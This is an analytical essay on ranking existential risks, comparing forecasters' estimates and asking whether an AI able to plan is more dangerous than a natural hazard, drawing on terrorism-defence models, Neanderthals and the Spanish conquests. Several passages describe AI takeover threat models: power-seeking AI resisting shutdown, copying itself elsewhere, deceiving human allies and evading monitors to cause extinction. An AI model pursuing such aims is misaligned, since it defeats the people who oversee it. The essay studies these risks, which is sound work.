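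| Threat | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe | Ord's view in 2024 | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | Mixed | 2.1% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | Mixed | 0.8% | 0.01% | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | Up | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | Down | – | – | – |
| All natural risks | 0.01% | – | 0.05% | – | – |
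| All risks together | 17% | – | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey on pathogens, which is too few for a useful median. Ord did not publish new numbers in 2024, but said that none of his four main estimates had changed much and that developments in pandemics and AI were mixed. On AI, governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but companies were racing each other, and the shift from game-playing agents to language models had both good and bad effects.

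AI has the highest estimate for extinction or existential catastrophe in every column. As Mandel (2023) points out in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, experts and superforecasters both consider extinction through AI just over five times as likely as extinction through nuclear war. There is less agreement about second place. Ord considers engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters considered nuclear war seven times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pathogen.

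The superforecasters considered nuclear war the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at nearly twice the probability of AI. Dividing each threat's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to kill almost everyone. This ratio is 18% for AI, 1.9% for nuclear war and 1.3% for engineered pathogens. AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, and their ratio for AI is 25%. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match what any one person believed. But they suggest that AI ranks first for extinction mainly because forecasters thought an AI catastrophe much more likely to be total, rather than more likely to happen. This supports Karnofsky's claim about capacity more directly than the ranking does.

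Opinions about AI were also the most divided. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Even the sceptics' figure is 12 times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from all natural causes over a similar period.

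Governments have also begun to make comparisons. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the research organisation produced under a 2022 US law, compares AI with asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change. RAND includes disasters that would set civilisation back as well as those that could end it, so a hazard on the list may not be able to end civilisation. RAND expects the overall risk to rise in the coming decade because of human activity, and it treats AI partly as something that could make the other hazards worse.

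### Where the numbers come from

Ord estimated his figures for AI and pandemics rather than calculating them from data. In *The Precipice* he says that they are of the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Readers cannot check all the reasoning behind them, because he says that they also reflect knowledge he could not fit into the book. It is unclear whether his figure for AI covers only systems that pursue their own aims or also includes deliberate misuse.

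One critic of the book made the reasoning explicit by breaking each risk into steps and giving each step a probability. For an engineered pandemic, a pathogen able to kill everyone has to be possible (1%), feasible to make this century (10%), and actually made and released (20%). Public health measures and medicine then have to fail everywhere (10% each). Multiplied together, these give a risk of 2 in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. For AI, the critic gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive within a century. He then gave 10% each for the AI being able to take control, having a reason to, and either causing extinction or keeping control for good. The result is 1 in 2,000, 200 times lower than Ord's figure.

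The method is transparent, but the results depend heavily on guesses. If the last three figures for AI were each 30%, the risk would be 27 times higher. The steps also affect each other. A disease that defeated every government's health measures would probably be hard for medicine to stop too. If the chance of medicine failing were then 50%, the pandemic figure would be five times higher. Multiplying many small guesses can give a very low number even when there is no strong evidence against any single step.

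Even the critic's figures put AI first, at 250 times the risk from engineered pandemics and five times Ord's estimate for all natural risks. Someone can therefore think Ord's numbers are far too high and still agree with his ranking.

In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the arguments for high estimates of several risks, including those from climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, and finds them too weak. He is right that an estimate of a danger's probability needs evidence, however important the danger is. But the weakness of these arguments is not strong evidence that the risks are very low. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change would have seemed extremely implausible a century ago.

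### The difficulty of very small probabilities

People find it hard to estimate the probability of events they think almost impossible. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million, enough to turn 2% into 1 in 50 million. This may be because percentages lead people to choose a whole number, while odds remind them of lotteries. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said in the discussion below its announcement that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, since they had thought about the questions before or were used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

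An effect of that size could overturn any comparison between human-made risks and the bounds on natural risks. It would affect the ranking of the human-made risks less if it lowered them all by a similar amount.

Scientists have this problem too. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent found no probability in the technical report on ignition and nothing from which to calculate one. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, suggested that Compton made up the number "off the top of his head".

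Forecasts for different threats may be inconsistent with each other. Mandel collects forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In July 2023, the forecast probabilities for the cause of a global catastrophe, if one happens, were 41% for AI, 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change or geoengineering, and 3% for nanotechnology. These add up to 109%, without counting natural disasters. This suggests that nobody had checked the numbers against each other, though it may not be a contradiction, because different groups answered the separate questions and a catastrophe could have more than one cause.

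The results of AI expert surveys also depend on what they measure. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave an average 18% chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and a later one in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. A few very high answers raise an average much more than a median, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that experts had become less worried.

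The usual reply to these criticisms is that people have to set priorities anyway, and a rough number is easier to question than a word like "unlikely". This is a good reason to publish estimates, though not to rely on their exact values.

### Testing the forecasters

The tournament's forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, but it also included questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual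 outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

The experts' estimates of extinction risk are not necessarily more accurate than the superforecasters'. Across all the questions that have answers so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or continued the existing trend. People's short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Underestimates of AI progress are evidence that powerful AI may arrive sooner than the superforecasters expected, but not that it will be harmful. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

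### Agreement on the ranking

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction through AI differed by a factor of eight, but both groups thought it about five times as likely as extinction through nuclear war. The group that was more pessimistic about AI was therefore more pessimistic about nuclear war by a similar factor. Individuals who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war. A general tendency to expect disaster would explain both patterns, which is a reason to trust people's rankings of these threats more than their percentages.

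These forecasters did not reach their agreement independently, which makes it weaker evidence. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement. Ord's work is well known in that movement, and many people in it consider AI the greatest threat. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take speculative dangers seriously.

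The public appears to share the experts' concern. Mandel reports that 912 college graduates put the chance of extinction through AI at 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. The public has usually been more worried than experts about other technologies, such as nuclear power. Mandel says the basis for the agreement on AI "remains obscure". The two groups could have reached similar numbers through different arguments, or because they had read the same news about ChatGPT.

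The estimates also combine the chance that AI systems will try to defeat humanity with their capacity to do so. Two people could both put the chance of extinction through AI at 1%, one because they think AI systems would easily win but will almost never try, and the other because they think AI systems will often try but almost always lose. Only the first would agree with Karnofsky about capacity.

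## How a planner differs from a natural hazard

Karnofsky's claim about capacity depends on AI systems being able to plan. Suppose a government builds grain stores in case an eruption ruins the harvest. The stores do not affect when or where a volcano erupts, but an enemy army might find out about them and burn them first.

Unlike a natural hazard, a planner can change its behaviour in response to people's defences. It can learn what people have done, predict what they will do next and choose another method. People can sometimes act on a natural hazard directly, as NASA showed when it changed the orbit of the asteroid Dimorphos, but an asteroid cannot adjust its course to counter them.

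Much of the research on this difference comes from studies of terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the American government had to protect the country from both terrorists and storms with one limited budget. Researchers asked whether it could use the same methods for both.

### Where to spend on defence

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites. If the danger is random, the defender should concentrate the money where it reduces the expected loss most. An adversary will look for the worst remaining weakness, so the defender should instead spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

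For example, a defender might have 60 units of protection to divide between two sites, only one of which will be hit. A strike would cause a loss of 100 at site A or 60 at site B, and each unit placed at a site prevents one unit of loss there. If chance determines the target, with probability 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, each unit prevents an average loss of 0.2 at A or 0.8 at B. The defender should therefore place all 60 units at B. A strike on B would then do no damage, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20.

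A planner who could see these defences and wanted to do the most damage would strike A and cause a loss of 100. The defender can limit the loss to 50 by spending 50 on A and 10 on B, which leaves 50 to lose at each site. No other division does better against a planner, because the two sites have 160 to lose in total and the budget removes 60. That leaves 100, so if one site has less than 50 left to lose, the other must have more.

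| Spending | Loss left at A | Loss left at B | Expected loss from chance | Loss from a planner's strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 68 | 100 |
| 60 on B | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 50 on A, 10 on B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 37.5 on A, 22.5 on B | 62.5 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 62.5 |

The bottom row divides the money in proportion to what each site could lose. Golany and colleagues note that proportional division is common in practice but not the best policy against either kind of danger.

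If the danger turns out to be chance, a defender who prepared for a planner by spending 50 on A and 10 on B loses 50 on average, instead of 20. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, study a defender who does not know whether the attacker is strategic, and picks the most damaging target after seeing the defences, or non-strategic, and attacks each target with a fixed probability. Using data on 47 American urban areas, they find that it is generally better to prepare for a strategic attacker, even when the attacker is much more likely to be non-strategic.

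The two-site example gives a similar result. If q is the probability that the danger is a planner, spending everything on B leads to an expected loss of

100q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 80q

The other plan always loses 50, so it is better whenever q is above 37.5%. A defender who thought the danger was 60% likely to come from blind chance should therefore still prepare for a planner. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen. These models also assume that the attacker sees every defence and never miscalculates. Shan and Zhuang acknowledge the common criticism that such models overestimate terrorists' knowledge and computing ability.

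### When defences change the attack

A planner can also decide how hard to try. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a defender who faces an attacker and a natural disaster at once. The chance of damage from either threat depends on how much the defender spends on protection from it, but for an attack it also depends on how much effort the attacker chooses to make.

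Zhuang and Bier find that more spending on security can lead an attacker to try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success, or to make less effort, because the attack has become less worthwhile. A burglar who finds a stronger lock may get a bigger drill or give up. If attackers try harder, each unit of security spending buys less protection, and the money may do more good in flood defences. If they make less effort, it buys more protection than the defender might have expected. Zhuang and Bier offer this as a qualitative insight and do not expect anyone to set a budget with their model, since its inputs are hard to estimate.

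The "all-hazards" approach favours measures that help in any emergency but does not explicitly consider how an attacker would respond. Grain stores, for example, would be useful after an asteroid impact, a large eruption or a nuclear war, but they would be useful against hostile AI systems only if the systems could not seize or destroy them.

### Probabilities that attackers can read

Brown and Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that an estimate of the risk of a terrorist attack can change that risk. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker reads the ranking. He rejects the top two because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. He carries out the third, so the two attacks that the experts considered most likely now have no chance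 of happening. Another attacker might instead carry out whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. The experts would then appear to have predicted it, even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because an attacker may find out things that the defenders do not know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. Protecting only against B makes sense if the attacker will choose the plan with the better estimated odds, but the attacker might test the plans before choosing.

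| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender protects against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The middle row is Brown and Cox's main case. The other rows follow from the same figures, assuming the attacker chooses A if both would work. When nobody knows what an attacker could find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here means protecting against both.

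They were replying to Ezell and colleagues, who in 2010 defended the use of probabilities for terrorism. Ezell and colleagues treat every probability as conditional on what the person estimating it knows, whether it concerns an earthquake, a failing machine or an attacker. They multiply the probability of an attack by its chance of success and the harm it would do, and regard the resulting expected loss as a useful first indicator of risk.

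There is a good case for estimating the probabilities of attacks. A government has to divide its budget, and the division usually reflects a view about which attacks are more likely. Writing down the probabilities lets other people check that view. Brown and Cox use probabilities throughout their own examples, and accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. Their argument is convincing against using a single fixed probability of attack, but not against estimating how that probability would change with each possible defence.

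Data on past attacks can mislead defenders in a similar way. In one invented dataset, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, even though both elite and ordinary attackers succeeded about twice as often with B. The overall rate for A was higher because elite attackers nearly always chose it, although they succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B. If the defenders strengthened their protection against A and the attackers switched to B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

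A survival record therefore shows less about planners than about natural hazards. A long period without a supervolcanic eruption is evidence that such eruptions are rare, because no one chooses when a volcano erupts. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success is high enough. Years of peace could mean either that the attacker is harmless or that the chance of success is still too low. Similarly, good behaviour by AI systems while they are too weak to win a conflict would be poor evidence of how they would behave once they could win.

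### Damage that resists repair

Carlsmith applies the distinction to AI by comparing it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but does not try to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up. AI systems that sought power would work against attempts to stop them. Carlsmith hypothesises that they would have a reason to do so whatever their final goals were, because power is useful for almost any goal and an AI system that people had switched off could not pursue its goals.

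Carlsmith uses the same contrast to separate dangers from AI. A faulty system that does not seek power may do great harm, but the harm is easier to limit because the system has only the power it already holds and will not try to keep it. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a fault before it caused an existential catastrophe. This point is about unintended behaviour, so it doesn't cover every way AI could do harm without an adversary.

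For the same reason, a hostile AI system might be difficult to turn off. International Business Times' *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reports a talk in which Bostrom asked, "where is the off switch to the internet?" People may depend on a system too much to turn it off. Bostrom also pointed out that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off but never did, because humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent system could do this better than humans can. It might copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to turn it off, or give people no reason to try.

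Both arguments are weaker for human-level AI than for superintelligence. In a talk published as *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, Carlsmith describes systems that actively work against people as a threat that humanity has basically never faced, but he is thinking of systems with greater cognitive abilities than ours. People have often fought opponents of roughly their own intelligence, and sometimes outwitted them. A human-level system could still plan to avoid being switched off, but people could also plan how to switch it off.

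### Pathogens adapt without planning

Pathogens are a difficult case, because their behaviour changes in response to our defences. When doctors use an antibiotic, it kills most of the bacteria, but any that happen to be resistant survive and multiply. Over time the drug may stop working, as if the bacteria had found a way around it. Carlsmith calls pathogens and computer viruses closer analogies to hostile AI than nuclear contamination is, but says they still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

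Bacteria lack foresight. Natural selection can favour resistance to a drug only once bacteria encounter the drug, and only if some of them already resist it or later mutate to do so. Doctors can exploit this by giving several drugs at once. Suppose that one bacterium in 100 million resists drug X and, independently, one in 100 million resists drug Y. Only one in 10 million billion resists both, so an infection may well contain no bacteria that do. A planner who knew that doctors were about to use both drugs could prepare for both.

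Smallpox circulated for centuries but never evolved a way around the vaccine, and health workers eradicated it. Natural selection also doesn't favour strains that reach the last people alive, because infecting a few families on a remote island does little to help a strain spread. The earlier definition therefore needs to be narrower. A pathogen and a planner can both respond to defences, but only a planner can do so before meeting them.

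An engineered pandemic could combine features of a planner and a natural hazard. Its makers could choose the pathogen's traits and where to release it, but they could not direct it once it was spreading. If the first pathogen failed, they might release another, so the danger would come partly from the disease and partly from the people behind it.

### Reaching the last survivors

In causing extinction, planning matters most near the end of a catastrophe, when most people are dead and the rest live far apart. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) ask how a global catastrophe could reach everyone. It might affect every habitable place, as a sufficiently deadly gamma-ray burst would, or people might carry it with them, like a disease. Otherwise, someone would have to spread it to everyone deliberately, because reaching everyone by chance would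 take such bad luck that the paper sets that possibility aside. The paper calls the deliberate case "agency risk" and gives humans, AI systems and aliens as possible agents. An agent could also anticipate people's plans for survival and try to defeat them.

In most disasters, people who survive the initial harm have some protection because nothing is searching for them. A threat with agency removes that protection, although a disaster without agency could also cause extinction if the survivors starved.

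Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express the probability of extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that a catastrophe starts, g the probability that it then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. If each is 10%, the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000. If an agent hunts for survivors and raises e to 50%, the risk is 1 in 200, although the catastrophe is no more likely to start. The superforecasters' estimates fit this pattern, since they implied that an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill almost everyone.

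Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that if AI went bad and killed 95% of humanity, the remaining 5% would die soon afterwards (HuffPost, *Artificial Intelligence Poses 'Extinction Risk' To Humanity Says Oxford University's Stuart Armstrong*). Today, that 5% would be about 400 million people, and if a pandemic had killed the rest, many of them could probably survive the aftermath. Armstrong's claim holds only if the AI systems have both a reason to kill the survivors and a way to do it.

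In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes how he and two colleagues assumed that an AI system was trying to cause human extinction and asked whether it could succeed. They concluded that launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the system would also have to infect or kill the communities that isolated themselves.

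The team found one method that would not require locating each community. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI system would have to arrange their production without international monitors stopping it.

According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI system would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed until extinction was complete. The team concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of these four. This supports the view that agency matters for extinction, but it also shows that an agent would need much more than a plan.

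An AI system's motive is less certain than Armstrong's remark suggests. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. That gives it a reason to kill soldiers and engineers, but hardly one to search for a few farmers with no electricity. It might still destroy their land for its own purposes, or decide that killing them would take little effort and remove a small future risk.

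The argument is stronger for disempowerment than for extinction, because AI systems could keep control without finding everyone. Survivors of an asteroid impact could rebuild their towns and armies without opposition, but AI systems that had taken over could stop any rebuilding they noticed. A planner can therefore make a defeat permanent while hundreds of millions of people are still alive.

### Deterrence and bargaining

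A planner's agency also helps defenders, because they can threaten the planner or offer it a deal, and neither would affect an asteroid. Brown and Cox point out that deterrence is important in security but plays no part in the analysis of safety systems. Zhuang and Bier mention several ways to deter attackers, such as making targets less attractive, reducing the attackers' capacity and giving them better uses for their resources.

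Suppose that a planner values a successful attack at 100 points and counts the effort and risk of retaliation in any attempt as a loss of 30 points. An attack is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 30%, so defences that lower this chance from 40% to 25% would prevent the attack altogether. A sea wall that reduces the chance of a flood by the same amount would still leave a 25% chance of a flood.

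Giving an attacker more information can also help the defender. In the third row of Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can test both plans has a 28% chance of finding that neither would work, in which case they call off the attack. An asteroid can't be deterred this way because it doesn't act on information.

Bargaining is possible because planners usually do harm to get something else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that in most wars the harm is only a means to an end, and the parties fail to reach solutions that would be better for everybody. AI systems that wanted computing power, or wanted not to be switched off, might prefer an agreement to a risky fight.

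This is a serious objection to treating a planner as the worst kind of threat, but it holds only if people know that the AI systems are considering an attack and what they want, each side believes the other's promises, and, above all, the AI systems have something to lose. If the chance of success in the calculation above rose to 95%, the planner would still gain on average after subtracting the full 30. An agreement made while both sides could hurt each other might not last if their relative power changed greatly, and a patient planner could sign one to gain time.

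Deterrence could still reduce the danger while AI systems were relatively weak, or if people controlled something the systems needed, but that would depend on people keeping their advantage. The Cold War shows both the value and the weakness of deterrence, since the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but Kennedy thought they had come close to one in 1962.

### Whether agency makes a threat worse

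A planner that is certain to attack is at least as dangerous as chance, if both can do the same damage at each site. The expected loss from chance is an average of the possible losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is the one a planner chooses. In the two-site example, the expected loss is 20 under the defender's best plan against chance and 50 under the best plan against a planner.

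The comparison changes if the planner might not attack. If it attacks with probability h, the expected loss is 50h, which is less than the natural disaster's 20 when h is below 40%. This assumes that the disaster is certain to happen. If the disaster had only a 1% chance of happening, its expected loss would be 0.2, and the planner would be less dangerous only if h were below 0.4%. Natural disasters large enough to end civilisation are so rare that an equally destructive planner could be the greater danger even if it were very unlikely to attack.

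The ability to plan makes an agent more dangerous than an equally destructive natural hazard if the agent is hostile and has enough power to carry out its plans. Burglars can plan, but they don't have the power to threaten civilisation as an asteroid could. Human-level AI would have to get most of that power from numbers and resources.

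## Rival planners in the past and other candidates

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky names only AI and, in a footnote, aliens as candidates for a rival that could overpower humanity. Any other candidates would have to plan and develop technology about as well as humans can, share an aim against humanity as a whole, and have the means to outnumber it or gain more resources than it has.

The condition about humanity as a whole excludes the most candidates, but there is a reason for it unrelated to AI. Only a rival to everyone could end civilisation for good. When one human society conquers another, the winners go on farming, trading and governing, so civilisation continues even if the losers' way of life ends.

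Some groups have wanted to destroy humanity but lacked the means. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected the end of the world, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Other groups have had far more power but were not hostile to humanity as a whole.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. They made tools, hunted large animals and survived several ice ages. They disappeared after *Homo sapiens* moved into their territory. If our ancestors drove them out by outnumbering them, that would be the closest precedent for what Karnofsky fears, with humans as the rival.

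In 2019, *Living on the edge* called competition for food the most commonly accepted explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. On this view, *Homo sapiens* had better tools, greater cognitive abilities, a broader diet and wider social networks. Experts were less convinced of this than the paper suggests. In *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) asked 216 respondents, most of them academic researchers, to score possible causes from 0 to 6. Demographic causes averaged 3.4, environmental causes 3.1 and competition with modern humans 2.4. The Neanderthals' small population scored highest of any single cause, at 4.4.

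Among the factors averaged under competition, respondents gave modern humans' social advantages 3.2, the same as climate, but their cognitive advantages only 2.2. They disagreed widely about both. The survey measures opinion, and only 29% of the researchers invited by email responded, but it gives little support to the idea that cleverer humans simply outcompeted less clever ones.

Small populations can die out without any rival, because relatives have children together, people struggle to find mates, or a run of bad luck in births and deaths wipes out a group. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019) modelled these processes and concluded that they might have been enough on their own to cause Neanderthal extinction. Newer evidence counts against the inbreeding part of this explanation. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and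 colleagues (2026) obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived within about the last 12,000 years of the species. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, and the best-preserved genome, from a woman who lived in Belgium 45,000 years ago, showed no sign of recent inbreeding. Bad luck could still have wiped out small groups even if they were genetically no worse off than their ancestors.

Climate alone also does not explain well why Neanderthals disappeared when they did. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimates how much land had a climate that suited them. The area was small when they disappeared, but it had been about as small roughly 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived both times. The paper suggests that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* may have made the difference.

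Our ancestors could have contributed without fighting. According to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025), nobody has substantiated the proposals of direct confrontation, but the mere presence of *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthals out of the best land. Biologists have long held that two species that live in the same way in a uniform environment cannot coexist indefinitely. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the two populations began at equal size and modern humans raised 2% more surviving children per generation. After 250 generations, or about 7,000 years, the ratio between them would be

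1.02^250 ≈ 141

so Neanderthals would have gone from half of the total to less than 1%. Nobody alive at the time would have noticed the trend, let alone planned it.

Neanderthals and modern humans had children together, so Neanderthals did not vanish completely. All 13 genomes from modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago contain Neanderthal DNA. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) proposes that repeated small immigrations of modern humans diluted the Neanderthals' genes. However, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none of the 16 late Neanderthals with suitable DNA had recent modern human ancestors, as we might expect some to have had if the model is right. One possible reason is that children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans.

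*Homo sapiens* probably played some part in the Neanderthals' disappearance, though nobody knows how large. The case supports Karnofsky's emphasis on numbers, since a population of capable planners gave way to a larger one. But there is no evidence that our ancestors had a common aim, so it does not support his picture of an attack. It also suggests that the condition of a shared aim may be too strict, since rivals can displace a population without intending to.

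### Cortés in Mexico

The Spanish conquerors' intentions are clear, unlike those of Stone Age hunters. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers. The following year, the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and he took shelter in the city of Tlaxcala, which was hostile to them. From there he launched a general uprising. Some city-states joined him, some stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to remain neutral, and others changed sides.

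Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* gives the numbers for the final assault in May 1521:

| | Cortés's side | Aztec side |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish troops | about 1,000 | none |
| Local warriors | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Boats | 13 | 400 |
| Cannons | 16 | none |

Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that won. The conquest therefore shows that a small group can lead one part of a divided population against another, not that 1,000 people can defeat an empire by themselves. Afterwards, the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

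Allies reduce the strength that a rival needs. Suppose that a population has total strength H, that a share s of it joins the rival, and that a share n stays neutral. If strength simply adds up, the rival wins when its own strength r satisfies

r + sH > (1 − s − n)H

which rearranges to

r > (1 − 2s − n)H

A rival that nobody joins and everybody resists must be stronger than the whole population to win. If 20% join it, 40% stay neutral and 40% resist, its own strength need only exceed a fifth of the population's. On the lower estimates for Mexico, each side had the same number of local warriors, so even a small force with horses, steel and cannons could decide the outcome.

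Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final assault and killed people on both sides, but most of the Spaniards had probably survived it as children and were immune. Some critics of Kokotajlo's argument think that disease, rather than strategy or technology, decided the outcome. An epidemic can break an army's chain of command by killing its commanders, so it may weaken the army by more than the share of people it kills. But Cortés still had to fight for the country, since the Aztecs could field at least 80,000 warriors in 1521.

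In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo objects to the assumption that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else combined. He later read historians' accounts of the conquests and did not change his mind. His other cases are Francisco Pizarro, who entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without much help from disease. Albuquerque's success is less striking because taking ports is easier than taking an empire.

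Famous conquerors are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Spanish territory again. The conquests show that a small group of planners can sometimes take over a much larger society, but not how often such attempts succeed.

Cortés's alliance with Tlaxcala both supports and weakens Karnofsky's argument. A rival might not need to outnumber humanity if it could recruit enough people, as he suggests AI systems could do through promises, threats or deception. However, Tlaxcala joined Cortés to defeat an enemy it already had. A rival to all of humanity would have to hide its aim from its human allies, or persuade them that they would be better off under its rule than under their neighbours'. Cortés did not face this problem because he aimed to rule Mexico, and millions of its people survived as his king's subjects.

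### Companies and states

If dangerous rivals are groups that pursue their own goals with more ability than any individual, the world is already full of them. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes this objection in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She takes a standard argument for existential risk from AI and replaces the AI systems with corporations:

1. Corporations pursue goals.
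2. Those goals are not the same as human welfare. A company that cares only about revenue might serve people well until it became powerful enough to profit from harming them.
3. Corporations can do far more than individuals, so power and resources will tend to flow to them.
4. Corporations will therefore take control of the future away from humans, with terrible results.

Corporations cause harm, but few people expect them to end civilisation. If the argument fails for corporations, its proponents must explain why it succeeds for AI.

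The usual answer is that corporations consist of humans. Their staff can refuse orders, strike or talk to journalists, and a company that killed everyone would have no workers, customers or shareholders left. Grace accepts that this may be the relevant difference, but says the argument about AI then has to include it. Karnofsky's version largely does, because a company's members are part of humanity and so cannot outnumber it, and most of them want the same things as other people.

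The objection works better against arguments that rely only on goals and competence. It also shows that human organisations are relatively safe because they depend on people. A company whose work was done entirely by machines would lose much of that restraint, even if its legal form and stated goals stayed the same.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that the American and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company, so anyone who uses human organisations as evidence should look at states first. States have a less reassuring record than companies, having fought two world wars and built enough nuclear weapons to endanger civilisation. People inside them have sometimes prevented disaster, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov may have done in 1983 when he judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. But others have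 carried out orders to commit mass murder, so the fact that states are made up of people is an unreliable safeguard.

No state has been a rival to humanity as a whole. Even the most populous, India, has less than a fifth of the world's people, and a government that destroyed the rest of the world would lose its trade and probably its own people's food supply. States belong in the comparison mainly because they could start a nuclear war, which could end civilisation even if no one wanted it to.

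### Extraterrestrials

Hostile aliens who could reach Earth would meet all the conditions. Karnofsky discounts them because there has been no sign of an invasion in millions of years, but the strength of this evidence depends on why aliens would come.

If aliens could arrive at any time, regardless of what happens on Earth, the absence of past invasions is good evidence that the risk is low. The formula used for natural hazards gives a likely upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, based on two million years without an invasion. If Thomas is right about survivorship bias, the bias does not weaken this evidence much.

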